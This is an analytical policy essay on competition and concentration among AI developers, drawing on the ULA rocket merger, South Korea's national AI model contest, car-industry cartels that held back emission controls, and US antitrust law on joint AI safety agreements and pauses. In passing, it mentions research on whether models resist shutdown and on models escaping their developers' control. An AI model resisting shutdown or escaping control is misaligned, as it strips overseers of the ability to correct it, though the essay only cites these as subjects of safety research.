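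- ULA had to cooperate with all satellite makers on equal terms, including Northrop Grumman, the main rival of its two parents.
- When Boeing or Lockheed sold the government a satellite already delivered to orbit, they had to give other rocket companies equal consideration.
- ULA and its parents could not pass each other their competitors' secrets.

The Secretary of Defense appointed a compliance officer who could inspect the companies and interview their staff. *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (2007) argued that regulators had needed no special test for national security, because it depended on the factors they weigh in any merger: price, innovation and quality, which on this view includes reliability.

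Critics did not think the conditions were enough. The watchdog group POGO (2006) had warned of repressed innovation and a dangerous legal precedent. SpaceX, then a four-year-old company whose only launch had failed, also objected in *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006).

ULA did prove reliable, launching more than a hundred times in its first ten years without a total loss. The merger's contribution is harder to judge, since Lockheed's Atlas V hadn't failed before the merger either. By contrast, one of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets broke up on a flight to the space station in 2015 and another exploded on the pad the next year, so the Pentagon had reason to care about experience.

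The monopoly's effect is visible in launch prices. In 2016 the Air Force gave SpaceX its first contract to launch a GPS satellite, for $82.7 million, and said the price was about 40 percent below ULA's. ULA hadn't bid, so nobody knows what it would have charged against a competitor.

SpaceX entered the military launch market after first working for NASA and commercial customers. NASA needed cargo carried to the space station. It began funding SpaceX in August 2006, two months before the FTC approved ULA, and in 2008 ordered twelve cargo flights for $1.6 billion. Commercial satellite owners also bought launches. By the time SpaceX sought military work, it had the record of success the military required. Even so, the Air Force gave ULA a large order without competition, which led SpaceX to sue in 2014, and did not certify the Falcon 9 until May 2015.

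ULA's monopoly on these launches lasted almost nine years, a long time for taxpayers but not permanent entrenchment. It ended mainly because another part of the government and some private customers were willing to buy from a company the Pentagon didn't yet trust. The FTC's conditions probably had little to do with it.

### South Korea's elimination rounds

A government can try to keep the developers it backs from becoming entrenched by making them compete again every few months. South Korea has done this since June 2025 with its project to build national AI models. The Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, each a group of organisations led by a company, and set them a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry drops the weakest teams after each evaluation and gives the remaining teams computing power.

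The first round, in January 2026, showed that large companies could be eliminated. The ministry cut NC AI and the team of Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine. It then changed its rules to admit another team, led by the start-up Motif Technologies. Someone worried about entrenchment would welcome a late entrant, but changing the rules halfway made the contest look less fair.

Motif was also eliminated in August. The second round awarded 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for users' opinions (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, which put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The models from the three teams that advanced scored 37, 35 and 31.

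Motif filed an objection asking how the best model on the index had finished last and whether users had known whose model they were testing. It said it didn't want the decision reversed. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's complaint that a 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. The lead shrank because the index counted for 25 points, and a quarter of 16 is four. Motif's lead over the other two teams was worth even less, and a team could lose several points on usability.

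The ministry answered that it wanted models people would use, and that it had agreed on the criteria with the teams and published them in advance. It didn't publish the teams' individual scores, for fear of harming the companies. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation reasonably favored useful products or just favored well-known companies. The surviving teams included two from big conglomerates, LG and SK, and one start-up, Upstage.

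The prize is useful but not enormous. An (2026), for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes an official's estimate that each surviving team would receive computing worth about 40 billion won, or $30 million, over six months. The ministry offered Motif no special help, though Motif can apply to other programmes. The official verdict may hurt a losing company more than the lost computing does. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) cites an industry official who said people had worried from the start that companies dropped from the contest would look technically weak.

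In August, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. The contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027, but the government now plans to start a separate programme for frontier models in March, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials are considering incentives for finalists that join the new programme.

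An advantage that expires every six months can't entrench anyone. The concern would arise if finalists carried it into a far larger programme, because they would then benefit from a verdict that Bae himself thinks may rest on outdated tests. If the new programme lets Motif and Naver compete on the same terms as the finalists, the Korean design will have worked as intended. The early rounds have at least shown that a government can withdraw its backing from a powerful company, which the SEC never had to do with the big three.

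### Where AI meets the premises

The American review of powerful models under Executive Order 14409 most closely resembles the credit-rating case. It offers a scarce official evaluation on unequal terms, since the framework is secret and makers of open-weight models don't know whether they can take part. The Genesis Mission Consortium fits the comparison less well, because its membership is large and still growing.

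It is much less clear whether customers will rely on the review. Unlike rocket makers in 2006, AI developers have a huge private market. A newcomer unknown to the NSA can build a reputation by selling to software companies, much as SpaceX built its own through work for NASA and commercial satellite launches.

The danger is that private customers copy the government's list. Suppose an insurer decides that hospitals should use only AI models that have been through the federal review. A hospital's purchasing department, which can't evaluate a model itself, turns that into a list of five approved developers. A few years later the review has changed or a new president has scrapped it, but the list is still in the purchasing manual. This protects incumbents even though nobody intends it to, because copying names is easier than writing a standard, as the pension funds found.

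Officials could make this less likely by publishing as much of the test as security allows, putting an expiry date on every result, and telling agencies to write criteria instead of company names into their contracts. These steps would take little effort now but would be far harder once company names had spread through contracts.

ULA suggests another way that concern for safety could lead to concentration. The Pentagon argued that a busier, more experienced workforce makes fewer mistakes, and the same argument could easily be applied to AI. Two developers that merged their safety teams might catch more problems, and a government frightened by an accident might welcome the merger. But the Pentagon was the main customer for the rockets, so it would pay if the merger raised prices. The government buys only a small part of what AI developers sell, so most of the cost of a mistaken merger would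 fall on other people.

### Reviewing developers instead of models

Some reformers want the government to choose which developers to review instead of which models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed this to President Trump in May, three weeks before he signed the order. It argued that a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date, because what an AI system can do also depends on the software around it and the computing power available to it.

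The group would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past twelve months or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. It would count affiliated companies together, so that no developer could avoid coverage by splitting up. Smaller developers would have no obligations.

Exempting small companies seems to do the opposite of entrenching incumbents, since only the big companies carry the burden of review. A start-up is clearly better off exempt than reviewed, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. If a review took $2 million of staff time, it would add 2 percent to the training budget of a developer at the threshold, but it would use up 40 percent of the budget of a start-up with $5 million to spend.

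But exempting small developers from a review can put them at a disadvantage once buyers value it. Credit raters without the SEC's label have always been free to publish their opinions, but some customers couldn't use them. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants federal contracts to depend on a completed evaluation and a "greenlight for release". An exempt small developer that could not get the evaluation could not get the contract either. The remedy is to let exempt developers volunteer for the same review at a price they can afford. The group's other proposals would also help, particularly a public catalogue of methods and findings and the use of independent experts alongside those from leading companies.

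Dollar thresholds can also weaken safety, because a small team can sometimes build a very capable model, as Motif did in Korea. As training gets cheaper, developers below any fixed threshold will be able to build models with more dangerous abilities. The group's complaint that thresholds for models go out of date therefore applies to dollar thresholds too. Lowering the dollar thresholds would cover more of these developers but also burden more of them, so a government that cares about both safety and competition can't avoid a trade-off. Publicly funding small developers' reviews would reduce it.

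### If computing costs already keep newcomers out

Defenders of government backing have a good reply to these criticisms. They argue that critics blame the White House accord for market concentration that comes from the cost of training a frontier model, which hardly anyone can afford. The companies that signed the accord were already the leaders, and if the President cancelled it, the same few would still have the chips, electricity and engineers.

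The reply is right about how the field became so concentrated, since most of the American backing dates from 2026, too late to have caused this. It also fits the history of xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 and which needed only money to be among the leading developers three years later.

It is less convincing about the future. Rockets were expensive too, and the billion dollars did not stop SpaceX. But SpaceX couldn't buy a record with a customer that refused to try it. When high costs leave only two or three possible challengers, a further obstacle that discourages one of them does more damage than it would in a crowded market. And if training a competitive model becomes much cheaper, official recognition could become the main thing newcomers lack, as it did in credit rating, where starting a firm takes little money.

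Companies that have the computing power but not the endorsement provide a test of the two explanations. Microsoft and Amazon have enormous data centres, and neither signed the September accord. If they do as well with banks, hospitals and government agencies as the signatories do, computing power is the deciding factor and the critics have little to worry about so far. If careful buyers start to prefer the signatories even though their models are no better, the endorsement has begun to work as a barrier.

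## Agreements between rivals that held safety back

A closed group can do harm without shutting anyone out of the market if its members agree on how much effort to put into safety. A company normally has two reasons to make a product safer than the law requires. Some customers will pay for the extra safety, and a company that falls behind a safer rival looks bad. If all the rivals agree on the same level of effort, no member can win customers by doing better, and none looks careless because customers have no safer product to compare with.

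Suppose that two carmakers could each fit a cleaner exhaust system for $10 million. If only one does, it takes $15 million of profit from the other. Each company is then better off fitting the system, whatever the other does. But if both fit it, neither gains any customers and each has spent $10 million. Both would therefore be better off agreeing not to fit it, but the public would breathe dirtier air.

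These agreements also deprive regulators of evidence. Officials who want to tighten a standard need to know what is technically possible, and the best proof is a company that already meets the stricter standard.

### Floors and ceilings

Not every agreement on safety works this way. Suppose that three AI developers, left alone, would test a new model for 10, 20 and 40 days before releasing it. The effect of an agreement depends on whether it sets a floor (a minimum), a ceiling (a maximum) or a single level for everyone:

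| Agreement | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 20 days | 40 days | 23.3 days |
| At least 25 days | 25 days | 25 days | 40 days | 30 days |
| At most 25 days | 10 days | 20 days | 25 days | 18.3 days |
| Exactly 25 days | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days |

In the bottom row, the average rises slightly, so the developers could honestly call the agreement an improvement, but C, the most careful of them, has given up 15 days of testing. If C would have used those days to find a fault that all three models share, everyone is worse off.

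### The American smog case

In the 1960s cars caused about 60 percent of air pollution in the United States, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop pollution controls together, according to *Autos*, a Time magazine report from the period. Despite this encouragement, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had used the cooperation to hold the controls back since 1953. It named seven smaller carmakers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

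Nader's *Smelly Business*, a critic's account, quotes the charge that the companies had conspired to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. Their joint work was based on a July 1955 agreement to share patents on pollution controls. Sharing patents can spread an invention quickly, because nobody has to negotiate a licence, but it also gives each company less reason to look for a better device. Full sharing without a joint budget had the same effect in the model of two rival firms.

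The Justice Department had decided against criminal charges, and in October 1969 the Nixon administration settled the civil case with a consent decree, a court order both sides accept. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

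The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced those terms with narrower ones for a further five years. Lawful joint research could continue, but the companies could not agree to delay installing a device or to restrict each other's choice of installation date. Nor could they agree to withhold their individual statements from regulators, although they could now file a joint one. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements when they made them, including any agreement to:

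- restrict publicity about research on pollution controls
- share patents that they had not yet obtained
- assess together what an outsider's patents were worth

These terms suggest how a joint research programme could slow an industry. If the companies share future patents, none can get ahead through its own research. An outside inventor can't get the companies to bid against each other if they decide together what a patent is worth. A common installation date makes the fastest company wait for the slowest, and restrictions on publicity keep regulators from finding out that it was ready earlier.

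No court found that this had happened. The companies settled before anyone testified, and they admitted nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected New York City's appeal over the settlement in *City of New York v. United States* (1970). Fifteen states asked the same court for permission to bring their own case (State of Washington, *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, 1970). But by the time of a 1973 ruling in related lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

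The joint programme also did real technical work. The 1982 judgment lists hundreds of its papers, including one from General Motors on running a catalytic converter with unleaded fuel and Ford's 18 pages of comments on it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the mid-1970s. This work doesn't clear the companies, because engineers can do good research while executives agree on when to use it. For the same reason, the amount of research a consortium produces is a poor guide to whether its members are holding back.

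### The German diesel decision

The European case is better established, because the companies admitted taking part. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The car carries the solution in a separate tank, so using more of it can make the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

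From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) coordinated the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between AdBlue refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. The European Commission found that they had colluded to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

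Companies can limit exhaust cleaning by agreeing on the size of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid and the distance a car travels between refills, even if no one mentions exhaust. With a 16-litre tank and a range of 16,000 kilometres (figures chosen only for the arithmetic), a car can use one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wanted to inject twice as much would have to depart from the agreement, either by fitting a 32-litre tank or by having drivers refill every 8,000 kilometres.

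In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, a total of €875 million, according to OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021). Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission took 20 percent off the fines because it had never punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of customers. All the companies got another 10 percent off for settling. The Commission dropped a similar charge about particle filters for petrol cars because the evidence was insufficient.

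The Commission did not determine whether the cars cleaned their exhaust better than the law required, because European law treats an agreement of this kind as an infringement whatever its effect. The BMW Group maintains that its tanks were much larger than agreed, that the Commission acknowledged this, and that the companies' fault was "excessive transparency" with each other. The Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the software that some carmakers used to cheat emission tests, a separate scandal.

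Because the charge was new, officials also told the companies which parts of their cooperation they would not pursue. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, lists eight:

| What the companies did together | Why officials did not pursue it |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company adapted it to its own cars |
| Focused joint research on liquid systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
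| Standardised the filler neck of the tank | Any bottle or pump would fit |
| Wrote quality requirements for parts | The requirements were minimums, and each company could go further |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all the cars |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warning light |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | Acceptable if they shared data only in anonymous, combined form |
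| Prepared a common position on future laws | Acceptable if they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market |

The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision, but its reasoning is fairly consistent. Officials accepted joint work that made the technology easier to use or left each company free to do better. They objected when the companies agreed on a feature that determined how well a car could clean its exhaust. The same engineers handled both kinds of work in the same series of meetings, so officials had to judge each topic separately.

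### Statistical evidence from research ventures

Authorities learned of the diesel cartel because a member confessed. Two studies have looked for signs of collusion in American research ventures where no member had confessed. Both use ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act, the 1984 law that reduced the antitrust risk of joint research.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, examined how companies' market shares changed after they joined research joint ventures. If joint research lowers the members' costs, they should sell more and take customers from outsiders. If members use the venture to restrict output and keep prices up, outsiders should replace some of that output, and the members' share should fall. The data cover 785 ventures from 1985 to 1999. Because large companies often belonged to several, the economists counted how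 many of its direct competitors each company met across all its ventures. In 1999, Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors across its ventures, but at most 5 in any single one.

On average, joining a venture made no clear difference to a company's market share. The results changed when the economists separated ventures by who belonged to them:

| Whom the company met in its ventures | Change in its market share over three years |
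|---|---|
| No direct competitors | +4.7 percentage points |
| A small network of competitors | +0.4 (no clear effect) |
| A medium-sized network | −0.9 (weak evidence) |
| A large network | −2.8 |

Duso and colleagues estimated that collusion began to outweigh any savings once a company's network included about 18 percent of its direct competitors. That threshold is uncertain, but 198 of the 678 companies that had joined ventures with competitors were above it at some point. A final version of the study was published in 2014.

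The test depends on several assumptions. The economists defined competitors by broad industry codes, so some of the companies they counted as rivals may have sold quite different things. Companies that are already losing customers may also be more eager to cooperate. The economists tried to correct for this using each company's past patents and size, but such corrections aren't certain to work. The test also works only if outside companies can take the members' customers. If every important company joined the same group, market shares might not change even if the members colluded heavily.

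Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, used a change in antitrust policy to test whether companies join research ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency programme much more generous, so that the first company to confess to a cartel, and its executives, could escape criminal charges. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The change made collusion riskier, because any partner might now confess, but it didn't change the benefits of research. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the new policy shouldn't have affected their decisions.

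Sovinsky estimated that the policy reduced the average probability of joining a venture by 41 percent among computer and chip makers, 34 percent among telecommunications companies and 33 percent among oil refiners. An earlier draft, by Sovinsky and Helland, put the drop at 33 percent for computer and chip makers and 27 percent for refiners. The estimates also vary greatly with how the market is defined, ranging from 20 to 94 percent for telecommunications companies.

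The policy applied to every company at once, so anything else that discouraged joint research in the mid-1990s could have caused a similar drop. Fines for cartels also rose sharply in those years, so a company that wasn't colluding might have avoided meeting its rivals because it risked a larger fine if the meetings were mistaken for collusion. Sovinsky describes the results only as consistent with collusion, which seems right.

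Both studies looked for companies that restricted sales or raised prices, and neither measured safety. A group could do either while taking great care over safety, or it could compete fiercely on price while agreeing to neglect safety. The finding that the danger depends on who is in the group does apply to AI. In these data, research ventures between companies that sell different things look harmless, but ventures that connect many direct competitors do not. A consortium of frontier AI developers would be of the second kind.

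### What outsiders could see in an AI agreement

The two car cases suggest three warning signs: a limit on effort, a shared date for introducing a safeguard, and secrecy about which company could do better.

An agreed ceiling on safety would be hard to recognise, because nobody is likely to write it down as one. The German carmakers agreed on tank sizes, and AI developers could similarly agree on how often a safeguard may refuse a harmless request. A stricter safeguard usually blocks more harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so this agreement would also limit how strict the safeguard could be. It would seem to be about convenience, because customers dislike refusals as drivers dislike refills. An outsider who read the agreement would have to understand the technology to notice its effect on safety.

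An agreement to introduce a safeguard on a common date is easier to notice. If five developers introduced the same protection in the same week, journalists would notice, though they could not tell whether the developers had agreed to wait for each other. Government deadlines make it even harder to tell. The White House task force's January date for minimum standards, for example, gives the signatories of the September accord an innocent reason to act at the same time. The effect on safety also depends on what the date covers. An agreement that nobody will introduce a safeguard before June delays the one that is ready in March, while an agreement that nobody will release a new model before June may give all the developers more time to test.

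Secrecy about which developers could do better on safety is the least visible of the three. If a developer had a better safeguard and had agreed not to mention it, the confidentiality that protects the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges and the government's model reviews would hide both the safeguard and the agreement.

A government could make its backing of a consortium conditional on two remedies from the smog decree. Members would send antitrust officials a copy of any agreement that restricts what they publish about safety, and each would keep the right to tell regulators what it can do, whatever the others say. Neither condition would require anyone to reveal a safeguard to the public.

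Leniency for companies that confess might help less in frontier AI than it did with diesel. A company confesses when it thinks that it has broken the law and that a partner may confess first. Developers who discussed safety at a meeting the White House arranged might not think they had broken the law.

### When a common minimum helps

None of this counts against agreeing on a minimum. In the example of the three developers, a minimum of 25 days more than doubles testing at the least careful company without reducing it at the most careful one. The least careful company often matters most, because a single badly tested model can do great harm however good the others are. European officials accepted the carmakers' joint quality requirements for parts because each company could go further.

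A minimum standard can become a maximum even if developers make no agreement and break no rule. Developer C may test for 40 days partly to show customers that it does more than B. If a consortium then certifies all three developers as meeting the standard, customers may stop looking for differences between them, and C may decide that 25 days is enough. This is the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

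Rivals who have to agree unanimously will also tend to set the floor at a level the least willing member already meets, say 10 days of testing. That changes nobody's behaviour, but officials may take it as the industry's honest view of what is possible and decide they don't need to ask for more. An outside body could set the number instead, after hearing from each developer separately. If it also published how many days each developer had tested, not just who had passed, developer C would still have a reason to test for 40.

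## How competition law treats safety agreements between AI developers

An agreement between AI developers on a minimum level of testing may make everyone safer and still break American antitrust law, because its legality depends on its effect on competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A developer can't violate it by deciding on its own to hold back a model for six months, but two developers that promise each other the same delay might.

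Lawyers call naked restraints illegal "per se", because courts condemn them without hearing the companies' reasons. They include agreements to limit output as well as agreements to fix prices. A joint pause in AI development is, in form, a promise not to develop or release products, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

### The joint-venture statutes

The main protection for joint research is still the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge a genuine joint venture by the rule of reason, even if the companies never told the government about it.

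To qualify for the act's limit on damages, companies must tell the Justice Department and the FTC, within 90 days of signing a written agreement, who the members are and what they plan to do. If a customer proves a loss of $100 million, the companies owe $100 million plus interest and legal costs instead of $300 million, though a court can still order them to stop the conduct that caused the loss.

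Testing and the exchange of research findings both count as joint-venture activities, so the act covers much safety work. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their own separate products, and most agreements that restrict their research outside the venture. OpenAI and Google could use the act for a joint laboratory that studies whether models resist shutdown, but not for a promise to stop training new models while the laboratory did its work.

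Notice also requires a formal contract, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that security work often moves too fast for one. An engineer who discovers that a trick for getting around safeguards also works on a rival's model wants to call the rival immediately, without first negotiating a contract. This is less of a problem for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members already share information under a written agreement and could presumably notify the government of it.

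### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for customers, and the Court would not consider whether engineering was an exception.

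Under the ruling, developers could still defend a joint safety test by showing that it costs less than five separate tests or helps customers compare models, because a court can count both as benefits to competition. They couldn't argue that competition itself makes AI dangerous. This is a problem for supporters of a joint slowdown, whose main argument is that developers rush because they are afraid of their rivals.

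Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court held that the danger to the public did not change its analysis. The scale of the risk from AI is a real difference, but a company would take a considerable legal risk by relying on it.

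### Asking the government first

Before carrying out a plan, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, for example, the department cleared a proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A commentary in ProMarket recommends business review letters for the coalition of companies using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for cyber defence, to keep the coalition from becoming a front for a cartel.

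A business review letter from the Justice Department often takes months, and the department can change its mind afterwards. The letter also doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general, who can still sue for triple damages whatever the department thinks.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which give the companies a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The emergency agency FEMA sponsored one in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Agreements to prevent cyberattacks or the theft of models would fit the act's purpose fairly easily, but an agreement about models that escape their developers' control would fit less easily.

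### Four agreements, from easiest to hardest

The legal risk rises as an agreement moves from what developers know to what they sell.

Sharing test methods is the safest of the agreements developers are likely to want. Each company can still test its models in other ways and release them when it likes, and the joint-venture act applies if the companies set up a proper venture. The main risk is that engineers comparing tests for an unreleased model may also reveal when it will launch, and rivals can use launch dates to coordinate.

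Incident reports carry more of this risk because they describe real products. Companies can reduce it by sending reports through a neutral body that removes names and commercial details, as airlines do. The risk depends more on what companies do with the reports. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. If three developers share a list of suspicious accounts, each can decide for itself whom to block, but a court may treat an agreement to block everyone on the list as a boycott.

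Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a common minimum standard too, but the history of safety standards gives judges reason to be suspicious. In 1980 makers of steel tubing for electrical wiring recruited new members to a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes a widely used electrical code. The steel makers claimed to be worried about fire, and their recruits helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic tubing by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a maker of plastic tubing $3.8 million, before trebling, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1988. Developers would face less legal risk with a standard that an open body wrote, that outsiders could meet on equal terms, and that any member was free to exceed.

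A minimum testing period can also delay releases, because developers who agree to test every model for at least 25 days have agreed not to release one sooner. A standard that specifies what a test must establish, but lets each company decide how long to test, avoids this problem and is probably also better for safety.

A joint delay of releases is the hardest to defend. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

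| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | Highest, because a court may treat it as a naked limit on output |

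Developers have little reason to trust the kind of pause that carries the least legal risk. Each company will believe that the others have stopped only if the pause includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties, but those same features would prove an illegal agreement in court.

The problem extends to modest delays. Executive Order 14409 lets the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days. Suppose three developers would each accept 90 days but fear losing two months to the others. Any of them can offer the longer period alone, but promising it to each other would risk breaking competition law. Felstead (2025) also warns about agreements that divide up a market, which developers might make unintentionally if they decided that only one of them should sell models with advanced skills in biology.

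AI developers may not agree among themselves to a voluntary pause, but they run much less legal risk if they lobby together for a law that pauses or slows all of them. The Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961, and if Congress passes the law, obeying it is not a conspiracy.

### The proposed exemption

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an exemption to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment on 13 July, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. Ten days later they introduced it as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

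The bill lists six risks, including theft by China and other hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Companies could share information and assistance to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. In court they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively for safety, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose.

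| Agreement | Likely treatment today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Rule of reason, with lower damages for a notified venture | A full defence |
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason | A full defence, but not for a boycott based on the reports |
| Common minimum standard | Rule of reason if members can exceed it | Unclear, unless the standard holds back releases and the companies give notice |
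| Joint delay of releases | Probably illegal per se | A defence if the companies give notice first |

Banks and Schiff presented the bill mainly as protection against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) does not mention joint delays, the bill's biggest change to the law. Google was the only frontier developer quoted in support. Other supporters included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two groups that seldom share concerns.

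The bill's safeguards are substantial but uneven. According to the announcement, the bill prohibits price fixing and boycotts, but the clause that names them applies only to sharing information and assistance. For a joint delay, the main safeguard is that its sole purpose must be safety. The companies must give notice, but they don't have to wait for an answer, and the bill doesn't limit how long a delay may last. The June version required notice to the FTC as well and let the commission seek an injunction, but the July versions left the FTC out.

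The notices would also be secret. The Justice Department would learn of a delay in advance, unlike the carmakers' dealings over exhaust controls, but customers and independent researchers might never hear of it. This secrecy is especially worrying when companies agree to limit testing. Some tests, such as having a model write working malware, are dangerous enough to justify a limit. But companies could also use such an agreement to do less testing, and outsiders couldn't judge which they intended.

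### The dispute of autumn 2026

Supporters of the exemption say fear of antitrust law already prevents useful cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not working together more. Legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. This may hurt small developers most, since they have fewer lawyers.

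There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. The exemption led to less sharing than the government had hoped. The Just Security article acknowledges that it may hardly have changed what was legal and that its value lay in giving companies certainty. The article comes from people with an interest in the matter, who developed the proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors. Their evidence comes largely from the companies that would benefit.

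In September the debate shifted from information sharing to the pace of development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. His reply weakens the claim that the law is an obstacle, since OpenAI would be one of the main beneficiaries of an exemption and was ready to start without one.

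Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which makes a subscription worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

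The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, will first have to show that the companies made an agreement. Courts dismiss complaints that allege only similar behaviour, and four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything. But companies can make an illegal agreement without signing a document, and a public proposal followed by public acceptance is at least suggestive of one. Amodei's request for a waiver could help the plaintiffs, who can say he knew the plan was risky, or Anthropic, which can say he was asking for permission before agreeing to anything. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which will be difficult if the companies keep releasing better models. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

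Officials were unsympathetic to the developers for other reasons. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because an antitrust exemption could cover the months or years before Congress passes any rules. But Ferguson's suspicion has a basis, because companies allowed to set their own limits might lose interest in having anyone else set them.

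In October the administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors, after they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The charge doesn't fit a slowdown very well. If the leaders stop and everyone else continues, their lead shrinks, and Anthropic itself has warned that less cautious developers could catch up. A slowdown is more like a cartel, in which the leaders save money by competing less hard with each other. The charge fits better if the members also kept safety information to themselves, or persuaded the government to hold outsiders to limits that the members had designed.

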